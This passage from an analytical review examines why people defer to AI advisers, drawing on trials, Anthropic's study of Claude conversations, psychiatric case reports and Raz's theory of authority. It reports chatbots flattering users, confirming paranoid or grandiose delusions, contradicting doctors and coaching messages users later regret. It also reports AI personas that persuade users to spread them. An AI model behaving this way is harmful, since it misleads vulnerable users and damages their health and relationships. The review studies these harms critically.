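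A third possibility is that the balanced AI reduced oracle requests by repeatedly showing people another way to use it. The trial can't distinguish this from an increase caused by the other two AIs, because no participant used an unmodified assistant.

There is no sign that the gap in oracle requests between the sycophantic AI and the other two widened over the three weeks, as it would if flattery made people more and more deferential. A direct comparison of the three trends found no significant difference (p = 0.99). Requests rose significantly over the 12 sessions only with the sycophantic AI, but the rise with the challenging AI was nearly as steady and just missed statistical significance.

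In the trial, people who used the sycophantic AI did report stronger intentions to act on its advice than people in the other two groups. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the balanced AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others.

### Whether people follow the advice

Most people say they follow the advice AI assistants give them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in a control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported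 what they had done.

Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had only talked about hobbies. People seem to count even small actions as following advice, given how many in the hobby group said they had done so. Trying out a new paintbrush might be enough. The difference of 16 percentage points is better evidence that people take advice about their problems seriously, though it doesn't show that they would have acted differently without the AI. Someone who had already decided to see a doctor could truthfully say they followed the AI's advice to see one.

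People didn't become much more careful when more was at stake. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice, the lowest rate at any level of severity. The researchers also had a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was, and found no clear link between these ratings and whether people followed it. However, most of the problems were fairly minor, so the trial is weak evidence of how people respond to AI advice on major decisions, such as leaving a marriage.

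Giving the AI participants' demographic details and survey answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing it to be especially safe or to give more practical advice made no reliable difference. A commercial assistant that remembers months of conversations has far more information about its user, so this information could have a larger effect in everyday use.

Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they followed the advice. The finding about believers goes beyond the surveys by Zheng and colleagues, which showed only that religious people ask chatbots for moral advice more often. But believers may have brought different problems or received advice that was easier to follow.

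The advice didn't improve well-being any more than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about it. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Roughly 6% to 8% of each group showed signs of worsening depression or anxiety.

People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed the advice may already have been more motivated to change their lives.

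The advice may still have been useful despite these results. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial couldn't test whether a chatbot is better than nothing. Good advice can also help without improving a person's mood, as when someone has a mole checked. The results also don't show that AI advice is safe in general, because the researchers filtered out harmful replies (0.09% of everything the AI wrote) before participants saw them.

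The weakest point is that people reported their own behavior. They knew the study was about advice, and some may have said they followed it to please the researchers or because they remembered meaning to. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured a real choice instead. Participants decided about a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

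Human advice had no effect either, so this doesn't show that people resist AI advice in particular. People may already know how they feel about giving to charity. Participants also rated the AI as more sycophantic than the human advisers. If the AI mostly endorsed what they already wanted to do, they could have followed its advice without changing their decision.

### Agreement during a conflict

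An AI that agrees with people can make them surer of what they already think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments on personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is in the wrong. They took the role of the person the users had voted against, then read a reply that either supported or criticized that person's behavior. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a supportive or critical AI over eight rounds.

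The table shows how the people who received support differed from those who received criticism, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled AI or human | 801 | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
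| Their own conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

Making amends meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behavior. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

The live chat is the best evidence about ordinary life, and its effects were the smallest. People know a lot about their own quarrels, so one conversation can change their views less. Still, the chat reduced people's willingness to make amends by half a point, about 10%, which is substantial for a single conversation.

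The comparison may overstate the effect of flattery because nobody in these experiments received a neutral reply. Some of the gap probably comes from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants had often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation, the sycophantic AI had not led people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from feeling right or wanting to apologize, but the result is a reason for caution.

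It is also unclear how many people in the live chats should have apologized. The researchers at least had the forum's verdict on the imagined disputes, but they knew only one side of the real ones. If a participant had done nothing wrong, an AI that talked them out of apologizing gave good advice.

Someone who becomes surer of their own opinion hasn't strictly deferred to anyone, but some participants may have thought they were getting an independent judgment. They often described sycophantic AIs as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the replies only repeated their own view.

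### Whether people discount advice from an AI

The second conflict experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues was a cleaner test than the labeled-partner experiment. An AI wrote all the replies, and the researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person.

People rated the same reply as lower quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. They were also less willing to ask the adviser again and trusted it less, especially its integrity, which they rated about a point lower on a seven-point scale. But the label had no significant effect on how much the reply changed their views. Replies that supported people made them more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, whichever label the replies carried.

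This seems to contradict Maier and colleagues, whose participants trusted the AI more than the human advisers. The difference probably comes from what the advisers wrote. The human advisers in that study were real people, and the AI shared more facts than they did and more often gave its opinion and justified its recommendations. People may start out slightly skeptical of an AI, then come to trust it when it gives a more thorough answer.

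Giving reasons can also make people less likely to follow advice. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), described in *Tailored to you* (2026), people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. In the 2025 experiment on ChatGPT's moral advice, people were influenced even when it gave no reasons. The results are compatible, because a bad argument gives readers something to object to that a bare verdict doesn't. If so, people can catch an AI's mistakes more easily when it explains its advice.

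In all these experiments, people could ignore the advice without penalty. None tested obedience to an order, so they provide little evidence about a user who asks "may I sleep now" and waits for an answer.

### What the experiments suggest about causes

Researchers and users have proposed several reasons why people defer to an AI. Some concern why people ask it for verdicts, and others why they accept them.

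**Perceived objectivity.** In the second conflict experiment, support made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, and both effects were stronger among those who considered the adviser objective. This fits the idea that people give more weight to a verdict they think is impartial. But it doesn't show that a reputation for impartiality makes AI more persuasive, because the replies were no more influential when they were labeled as AI. The researchers also measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, so some people may have called the adviser objective because they liked its verdict.

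In the August 2026 experiment, participants in the AI group described AI with a metaphor before the chat, and a language model rated how warm each metaphor was. People whose warmth score was one standard deviation higher had 55% higher odds of making an oracle request. The chat can't have produced this link, because the metaphors came first. But earlier use of AI might explain it, since people who already use AI for personal matters might both think of it warmly and be used to asking it for verdicts.

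Ibrahim and colleagues found stronger evidence that feeling understood draws people to an AI. They had 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the three-week trial, people were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the sycophantic AI as from friends and family, and feeling understood accounted for an estimated 59% of its advantage over the balanced AI.

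In the first conflict experiment, however, warm, informal replies changed people's judgments no more than machine-like replies with the same message. Warmth therefore seems to affect whether people go to an AI more than whether they believe it.

**Confident wording.** None of these experiments varied an AI's confidence while keeping its advice the same, so the evidence is indirect. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' tendency not to express uncertainty made people rely on them more. Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, draw on their own work with volunteers who support others with mental health problems. The volunteers felt that overly confident or prescriptive AI suggestions shifted responsibility away from them. But greater certainty did not explain why people in the three-week trial were drawn to the sycophantic AI. In a separate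 survey by the same team, people valued certainty somewhat more from someone close to them than from an AI.

**Constant availability.** Cheng and colleagues' donors most often said they asked an AI about personal matters because it was available. Availability can't explain the difference in the labeled-partner experiment, because both partners were available for the same length of time. But a person who can reach an AI at two in the morning may ask it many questions they would never have asked a friend, and an experiment with scheduled conversations can't detect that. Availability probably has much more effect on how often people ask than on how far they trust the answer.

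**Self-doubt.** Donors' comments support this explanation better than the experiments do. Before the August 2026 experiment, participants answered questions about their attitudes toward AI and their need for closure, which is a dislike of leaving questions open. None of the traits the researchers had planned to test predicted who would make oracle requests. But need for closure isn't the same as self-doubt, and all the participants had chosen a decision they were already unsure about, which would make it harder to see a difference between people who usually trust their own judgment and people who don't.

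**Relief from deciding.** One donor wrote of getting "decision overwhelm" and wanting "something else to take care of that for me". Sim and Choo describe a more serious case, in which relatives must make medical decisions for a patient who no longer can. They argue that an AI that had recorded the patient's wishes could ease this burden, provided it was clear who made the final decision. In the labeled-partner experiment, most of the extra oracle requests to the "AI" were for a decision, which is consistent with a wish for relief. But the researchers had asked people to discuss decisions, so such requests were likely to be the most common anyway. A more direct test would have an AI choose for half the participants and only lay out the options for the other half, then ask everyone how relieved they felt.

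## Evidence that users come to harm

The evidence of harm comes from recorded conversations, doctors' case reports and users' own accounts. These sources are better evidence that some people get hurt while using chatbots than that submitting to a chatbot caused the harm. None of the experiments followed people who treat an AI as their superior to see what happened to them.

### The link between authority projection and harm

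Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential and signs that harm had followed both mostly rose with the severity of authority projection in a conversation.

The study measured harm as the share of conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential that also showed actualized disempowerment. This share rose with the severity of all four amplifying factors and was most strongly associated with authority projection and attachment. So among users whose conversations already carried some risk, those who told Claude it knew best were more likely to report acting on a false belief or regretting something they had done.

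The rise in disempowerment potential was clearest for dependency and vulnerability. It may be less regular for authority projection because some users reach the severe level by using titles or role-playing, without handing over any real decisions.

The rating instructions probably create part of the link. The value judgment scale lists "I trust your judgment more than mine" as a sign of severe disempowerment potential, and the instructions for authority projection list "I trust your judgment over mine", so a single sentence can raise both scores. "Tell me what to do" is a warning phrase on the value judgment scale and recurs in the summaries of severe authority projection. Since one model gave both scores from the same transcript, some correlation would appear even if submission had no effect on anyone.

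This overlap matters less for actualized disempowerment, because the user has to report a changed belief or a regretted action. But conversation length could produce that link too, and the comparison doesn't adjust for it. Someone who writes 200 messages has far more chances than someone who writes five to say "you know best", and to come back and report that a message backfired. The "Master" conversations ranged from a single use of the title to more than 100 exchanges.

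Fewer than 200 conversations had moderate authority projection, so a few cases could noticeably change the rate at that level.

Even a strong link would leave most of the harm unexplained, because authority projection is rare. If a quarter of the 539 moderate and severe conversations showed signs of harm, that would be about 135 of the at least 720 conversations in the whole sample that did. In at least four in five of the conversations with signs of harm, the user would have said little or nothing about the AI's rank.

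### Signs of harm in the conversations

The table shows how often the rating model found each kind of disempowerment in the 1.5 million conversations. The severe rates come from Anthropic's summary, and the last column is the number of cases of apparent harm divided by the number of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

| What the AI affected | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual harm | Share with signs of harm |
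|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 conversations | 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) | 10% |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 conversations | None detected | 0% |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 conversations | 0.018% of all conversations (about 270) | 2% |

At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 a day with an apparently harmful false belief and 18,000 with an action that the user regretted or disowned.

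The count of zero for value judgments reflects the design of the test more than the behavior of users. A case counted only if the user adopted a moral view from Claude, later disowned it, and blamed Claude's influence, all in the same conversation. People usually take longer than one conversation to change their minds about right and wrong, and someone who has fully absorbed another's values has no reason to disown them.

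#### False beliefs

One summary covers about 50 cases in which users came to believe, for example, that dead people were alive and stalking them, that intelligence agencies were watching them, or that someone secretly loved them. They wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Some then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. According to the summary, the consequences included lost money, legal trouble and isolation. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended.

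Across the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the user brought a suspicion and Claude confirmed it, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN". The user then usually built on the answer and asked for more. Claude rarely fabricated claims outright. In this pattern Claude agrees with the user rather than the user obeying Claude, although a user who regards the AI as an authority may give its agreement more weight.

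The rating model also had to decide which beliefs were false. That is easy when the belief is that a dead relative is stalking someone, but much harder when it is that a colleague has hidden feelings, because such beliefs are sometimes true. The criteria also count conversations that strengthened a false belief the user already held, so some of the 720 users were probably mostly convinced before the conversation.

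#### Regretted actions

The second summary, also of about 50 cases, describes users who sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had written or coached. Many regretted it immediately. They wrote "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things", and some described being blocked or rejected.

These users come closer to obedience, because many followed the wording they were given, some against their own instincts. But they had asked for the message. Anthropic stresses that users in such conversations seek out scripts and verdicts and usually accept them with little resistance, rather than giving in to pressure from Claude. The summary doesn't mention users giving Claude titles or declaring submission to it.

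Other summaries describe users who submitted to Claude and also made serious decisions. In one group, users told Claude "you are my guru" and "without you I am nothing", and made major life decisions on its spiritual authority. In another, users called it their "highest level mentor" and relied on its verdicts to justify increasingly aggressive action against neighbors, relatives and business opponents. The researchers classified these conversations by their potential for harm, so the summaries don't show how the decisions turned out. Leaving a husband because Claude called him abusive, for example, could be a terrible mistake or a very good decision, depending on whether he was abusive.

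#### Why the count is probably too low

Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably a lower bound, partly because some users never realize that anything went wrong. User ratings support this. Among rated conversations, those with signs of an adopted false belief received more thumbs-up ratings than average, while those with signs of a regretted action received far fewer. People apparently notice a harmful action, such as sending a bad text message, much sooner than a mistaken belief.

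False alarms, on the other hand, could make the count too high. The researchers adjusted the instructions for detecting actual harm until they worked on a handful of known examples, and argue that an unreliable detector would have produced many obviously wrong results along the way. That is some reassurance, but if the model wrongly flagged even 2% of the 13,172 conversations with potential for distorted actions, those mistakes would account for nearly all 270 cases. The true number of harmed users is still likely to be higher than the count, because a single transcript gives little chance to see harm.

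Harm was concentrated in personal subjects. Signs of it appeared in about 0.65% of conversations about society and culture, 0.57% of those about relationships and lifestyle, and 0.34% of those about health. The rate was below about 0.1% in every other area.

### Asking before eating, taking medicine or calling for help

In one group of conversations, users asked Claude about nearly every health decision. They asked "can I eat this", "what should I take this morning" and "should I call 911", often several times a day and at unusual hours. They sent photographs for informal diagnosis and reported their vital signs as they measured them. Most still had some contact with doctors or other health workers but repeatedly put off consulting them because Claude answered immediately.

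Sharma and colleagues classified this group as moderately dependent, not as projecting authority. That follows from their rules, since asking "can I eat this" doesn't treat Claude as a superior. Users usually ask it to find out whether a food is safe, and people with kidney disease or a new prescription have good reason to. But some of these users also said they trusted Claude as if it were a professional doctor, which is at least a mild form of authority projection.

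The main danger is a delay in getting help. A man with chest pain who asks Claude whether to call an ambulance loses perhaps a minute if it tells him to call immediately, but he may lose hours if it tells him the pain sounds muscular. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of chatbots and mental health, raises a similar concern about people whose depression or suicidal thoughts are getting worse. A chatbot may delay their referral to a person who could help, and may be unable to connect them to a crisis line.

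The Claude summary reports delayed consultations, but not whether anyone became sicker as a result. It also doesn't show what these users would have done otherwise. Some might have called a doctor sooner, and others might have searched the web or ignored the symptom. The group is probably small, since groups of moderately or severely dependent conversations contained 55 conversations on average.

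Accurate answers don't always stop users from asking again. Another group kept asking about heart symptoms, cancer or HIV even though Claude gave them consistent information. In a related group, Claude often told users that they seemed to be seeking reassurance compulsively, and many agreed but then asked again. These users treated Claude's answers as something they needed, but the answers had little authority over what they did next.

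The clearest example is a group of users in suicidal crises who kept talking to Claude but refused, some of them angrily, when it suggested crisis lines and other human help. They depended on Claude without deferring to it, and they would have been safer if they had followed its advice. Submitting to an AI is therefore not always more dangerous than refusing its advice, because the danger depends partly on what the AI recommends.

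### Delusions and chatbots

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that the conversations feel realistic, while the technology is complex enough to leave room for paranoia about how it works, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models. Doctors and journalists have since described many cases that seem to fit, often calling them "AI psychosis", which is not a recognized diagnosis.

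A chatbot could be involved in a delusion in two ways. It might agree with a belief the patient already had, or the patient might believe or do something because the chatbot said so. Only the second case is deference, though the first can lead to it.

#### Two patients

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. His doctors attributed his manic state and psychotic features to substance use. A chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. The report includes excerpts from his conversations with the chatbot, which makes it better evidence than most press accounts.

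When the chatbot confirmed the man's delusions, it was agreeing with him. Its contradiction of his doctors is more relevant to authority, because a patient who sides with the chatbot has chosen it over people with medical training. But a man in a manic state may have wanted to reject the doctors' advice anyway and welcomed a second opinion that let him. The substances also give his illness a cause unrelated to AI.

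The second patient in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) was a 19-year-old who believed coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission". He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. His doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with an AI.

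This man was taking orders, but at first they came from the coded messages. His delusion began before his heavy use of AI, so the AI can't have caused it, though it might have kept it going. His parents also noticed that he had become more secretive, so he may have stopped taking his medicine without telling them. That would explain the poor result even if the chatbot had no effect.

#### How much the case reports add up to

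*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of 35 studies, lists hospital admissions, abandoned treatment, violence and suicide among the reported consequences of chatbot use, and links them to excessive validation. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. They include a 2005 experiment on long-term relationships with computer characters and a 2018 study of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, neither of which describes a case of psychosis. The review finds benefits as well as a potential for dependency in the Wysa study.

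*The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do. It also notes that some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it. Without the transcript, a doctor can't know whether the chatbot introduced an idea or repeated it. The review describes a proposal by Augustin and colleagues that this distinction breaks down over time, because a chatbot that copies a user's language, tailors its answers and tends to agree may eventually help to create the delusion.

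Delusions have also long drawn on new technology. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed they were receiving secret messages from the radio and then the television. It argues that chatbots differ because they answer fluently and can seem authoritative or personal. A person can also ask a chatbot to confirm a delusion, which was not possible with a newsreader on television.

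#### The woman at the beach

Many people who describe such experiences are not psychiatric patients. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) describes how Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to the beach in April 2025 for a sunset date with another writer, called Aven, who never came. CBS presents her story as one of several delusions among ChatGPT users, and says such delusions can develop when a chatbot affirms or encourages grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas.

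That explanation is about agreement, but Small also acted on her belief by getting ready and going to the beach. Her trip was obedience to the extent that she went because ChatGPT told her to, and wishful thinking to the extent that ChatGPT encouraged a hope of her own. The two are hard to separate in a long conversation, where the user and the chatbot both keep adding to the story.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that researchers should study how such conversations develop, since the risk tends to build over days or weeks rather than appear in a single message. It also describes people who report a "spiritual awakening" with a chatbot. These experiences can badly unsettle people, though doctors don't recognize them as mental illness.

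### Spiralism

Spiralism is a loose, quasi-religious set of ideas about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness that spread among chatbot users in 2025. Adele Lopez described it in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) after searching through at least hundreds of Reddit accounts.

As she describes it, a typical user's AI, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, seemed to "awaken" as a distinct character in April 2025. Over the next two months the user introduced it on Reddit, posted manifestos it had written, started online forums or websites for it, and spread prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. By July some users' accounts consisted almost entirely of AI-written text.

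This looks more like obedience than most of the delusion reports do. Lopez believes that the characters persuaded users to take on these projects, and says that most of the users didn't seem like people who would have started them unprompted. Users most often described the AI as a romantic partner, and next most often as a friend or brother. These are mostly relationships between equals, so many of these users might score low on authority projection even though they spend their days working for an AI. Elena is the opposite case, because she calls her assistant "Master" but ignores what it tells her.

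#### Whether the users were following orders

Several readers of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* disputed this interpretation. One suggested in the comments that users who believe an AI is conscious may post on its behalf for the same reason that people give humanitarian aid. If so, they are acting on their own values, though they may be mistaken about the facts. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of the explanation, and that the AI had also encouraged these users' inflated sense of their own importance. Another reader compared the chatbot to a curved mirror that enlarges whatever the user brings to it.

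Transcripts could help settle this, but Lopez found only a few. In those, the user had often begun with a prompt that someone else had written to produce an awakening. This partly supports her critics, because a person who asks for a mystical character and gets one has not been taken by surprise. It doesn't explain why some of these users then spent so much time with the character.

Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the Claude study, writes in *Persona Parasitology* that the discussion has so far been "fairly descriptive". He proposes working out what should happen if the characters do spread like parasites. For example, versions that persuade more people to repost them should become more common, whether or not they make their users feel better.

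#### How many people, and how badly affected

Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Even 20,000 would be about 1 in 40,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. But she could count only people who posted publicly, and spiralism encourages people to post, so her sample may overrepresent the most active believers.

Lopez considers psychosis the exception and many cases fairly harmless, but she thinks most involve some harm, mainly because the AI reinforced false beliefs. How much harm a reader sees depends partly on which beliefs they consider false. Lopez says she isn't worried about people who merely think their AI is conscious and their friend.

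One reader who had set out to study such characters described a worse outcome, an altered state from April to late June 2025 with grandiose delusions, little appetite and greater suggestibility. The suggestibility matters most here because it makes a person more likely to do whatever an AI proposes. But another commenter pointed out that the symptoms were those of mania. Lack of sleep can trigger mania without any chatbot, and the reader had also been short of sleep because of work.

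Lopez found that the people most at risk were heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with a mental illness or brain injury, and people interested in mysticism. To her surprise, sexual or romantic role-play with an AI didn't seem to raise the risk. If that is right, someone who calls Claude "Master" in a game may be at less risk than someone who asks it about their cosmic mission. However, Lopez formed these impressions from reading Reddit, and she had no comparison group of similar people who used chatbots without trouble.

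Claude users may have had a related problem at around the same time. Among the conversations they rated, the share with signs that the user had adopted a false belief rose from about June 2025, reached roughly 1% in August and then partly declined. The timing is only suggestive, because the kinds of conversations people rated were also changing.

### Evidence that points the other way

Heavy use of chatbots and strong feelings about them don't amount to a disorder. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that existing studies do not show true attachment or addiction to chatbots. Some Claude users called themselves "addicted", and the review is a reason to treat such words with caution. The finding is less relevant to authority projection, because a person can take disastrous advice from an AI without being addicted to it.

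Most people also seem to stay in charge when they use AI for important work. Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups run their own analyses of Claude conversations from April and May 2026. One of them, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that in over half of the conversations people gave Claude a consequential task, one that affected other people or would be hard to undo. Legal and financial questions were especially likely to be consequential. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word.

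These findings are evidence against treating delegation itself as a warning sign. They are weaker evidence about vulnerable users, who are a small minority and could be harmed without changing the overall figures. Users can also direct a conversation toward a bad outcome themselves, as many with persecution fears did.

Some people benefit from an AI's guidance. In some of Lopez's cases the AI seemed to have prevented a suicide, and in others it seemed to have caused one. The British trial by Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting harm to well-being from an AI's advice, which makes widespread harm from ordinary advice less likely. But each person had only one conversation, with harmful replies filtered out, so the trial doesn't rule out harm to someone who consults an AI all day for months.

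People rarely write a case report about a chatbot that told someone to see a doctor, so counting only published cases makes following an AI's advice look far more harmful than it is.

### Which comes first, submission or trouble

A user's submission to ChatGPT can come before harm, and so look like its cause, without causing it. Suppose a man stops sleeping, becomes convinced that he has a mission and starts calling ChatGPT his guide, then quits his job two weeks later. Mania could have caused his belief in the mission, then his devotion to ChatGPT, and then his resignation.

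Both explanations can be partly true. Mania might have led him to submit, and his submission might then have led him to resign when he asked ChatGPT whether he should and it said yes. If it had told him to sleep first and talk to his sister, the same submission might have led him to follow that advice and keep his job.

Some cases must also be coincidences. If, for example, 1 person in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, a service with 800 million users would have about 160,000 such users a year even if it had no effect on their mental health. Many would talk to it while they were ill, some of them about their delusions. A few hundred reports therefore can't show that chatbots have increased the number of psychotic episodes.

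The correlation in the Claude study has the same weakness. It shows that submission and signs of harm occur in the same conversations, but the study has no record of how each person was doing beforehand. Lonely or desperate people may be more willing both to look for a master and to send a message they'll regret. The researchers measured vulnerability separately, so they could have compared submissive users with other users who were equally distressed, but they didn't report such a comparison.

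To find out which comes first, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, starting before they treat an AI as a superior. Sharma and colleagues recommend user interviews, analysis of many conversations from the same user, and randomized trials. Interviews would be especially useful for the messages people regretted, because only the sender can say whether they trusted the AI's judgment over their own or were just in a hurry.

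## When deference is reasonable, and what happens if many people defer

Deferring to an AI can be reasonable. People follow doctors, pilots and tax advisers every day and are usually better off for it. Philosophers have proposed tests for when a person should let someone else's judgment replace their own, and deferring to an AI passes those tests for some requests but not others.

### Raz's test for legitimate authority

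The best-known test of when deference is reasonable comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He calls his answer the service conception, because an authority has to serve the people who follow it. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) both explain the argument, which has five steps.

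1. People have reasons to act that don't depend on anyone's orders. A mother whose child has a fever has reason to give enough medicine to help and not enough to harm.
2. An authority should base its instructions on those reasons and not on purposes of its own (the dependence thesis).
3. An authority is normally justified if people are likely to act on those reasons more successfully by following its instructions than by working things out themselves (the normal justification thesis).
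4. The matter must also be one where "it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself", in Raz's words as McBride quotes them (the independence condition).
5. If the conditions hold, the instruction replaces the person's own reasons on that matter. The person doesn't weigh it against them as one more consideration (the preemption thesis).

People who argue that an AI knows best tend to forget the fourth step. In the encyclopedia's example, a team of government psychologists could pick better friends for a man than he would pick himself, but he should still choose his own.

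#### A dose, a marriage and bedtime

Suppose a user named Leila asks an AI how much fever medicine to give her son, whether to leave her husband, and whether she may go to sleep.

The question of the dose easily meets the independence condition, because Leila gains nothing by calculating it herself. Whether it meets the normal justification thesis depends on how accurate the AI is and what she would do otherwise. She could read the leaflet or phone a pharmacist, so the AI has to be more reliable than those options, not just better than a guess. Ruth, the hospital pharmacist, knows doses well enough to catch many of the AI's errors. The same AI could therefore have authority over Leila but not over Ruth, since Raz's test applies separately to each person and subject.

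The marriage is different. The AI has heard only Leila's side, which is a reason to doubt that she would do better by following its advice. But even if the AI were the better judge, it couldn't commit to the marriage for her. By Kirby's account, Raz thinks that people partly define what is valuable for them by choosing their own projects and relationships. If Leila decides to stay and work on the marriage, that commitment gives her reasons to stay that she didn't have before.

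Sim and Choo found that ordinary people draw a similar distinction. They showed participants simulated AI agents that would speak for patients who could no longer decide about their own care. Participants asked whether an agent would make "their decision or the right decision", and were wary of agents that seemed to improve on their stated wishes.

Bedtime usually fails at the third step, because Leila knows how tired she is and the AI doesn't. It might still tell her something useful, for instance if she works night shifts. But "may I" asks for permission, and an answer such as "not until you have thanked me" rests on none of her own reasons, so it fails the dependence thesis too. (If she is playing a game whose rules she wrote, she isn't really deferring.)

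#### When the AI is right more often

Raz doesn't use numbers, but a rough calculation shows how an AI can be the better judge and still fail his test. Following it is better only if:

(AI's chance of being right − Leila's chance) × what is at stake > the value of deciding for herself

All the figures below are invented.

| Question | AI right | Leila right | Stakes | Gain from following the AI | Value of deciding herself |
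|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose | 98% | 80% | 500 | 90 | 1 |
| The marriage | 80% | 65% | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| Bedtime | 60% | 95% | 2 | −0.7 | 1 |

The AI is 15 percentage points more likely than Leila to make the right decision about the marriage. That advantage is worth 15 points to her, but making the decision herself is worth 25, so she should decide for herself.

Deferring about a marriage can still be reasonable. If Leila's husband is violent, the stakes might be 500 instead of 100. Following the AI would then gain her 75 points, and she should listen if it urges her to leave. The calculation also assumes that a right answer exists before she chooses. If her choice partly creates the right answer, the 80% and 65% have no clear meaning, which strengthens the case for deciding herself.

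#### Whether anyone owes an AI obedience

Someone can have good reason to follow advice without owing obedience to the adviser. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following every instruction. A client who ignores an instruction may be foolish, but the adviser has no standing to demand compliance. Raz replied that he was only explaining when people have a duty to follow, and that this duty need not be owed to the authority. On either view, a user who apologizes to Claude for doubting it has misunderstood the relationship.

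Terrible people can also pass Raz's test. In another example from the encyclopedia, a man who hates the Nazis agrees to run their weapons factory because his incompetence will slow production. He best follows his own reasons by doing the job they give him, but it seems perverse to say they have authority over him. The philosopher Nathan Adams would therefore also require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognize the responsibility that comes with giving instructions. An AI could meet the first requirement through a good record, but it is much less clear whether it could meet the second.

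### Believing what an AI says

Most people who consult an AI want to know what is true rather than be told what to do. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapted Raz's test to belief. Her *Epistemic Authority*, as Baril summarizes it, holds that I should treat a source as an authority if I conscientiously judge that believing it is more likely than working out the answer myself to give me beliefs that survive my own careful reflection. The source's belief then replaces my reasons on that question. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities, so her account doesn't rule out an AI.

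Her critics object mainly to letting an authority's answer replace the user's other evidence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities, but argues that a user should add the AI's answer to the rest of the evidence.

In simple cases, the two views lead to the same decision. Suppose the AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and Leila 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 86% of cases. Leila should side with it on either view, though she would be slightly less sure on Lange's.

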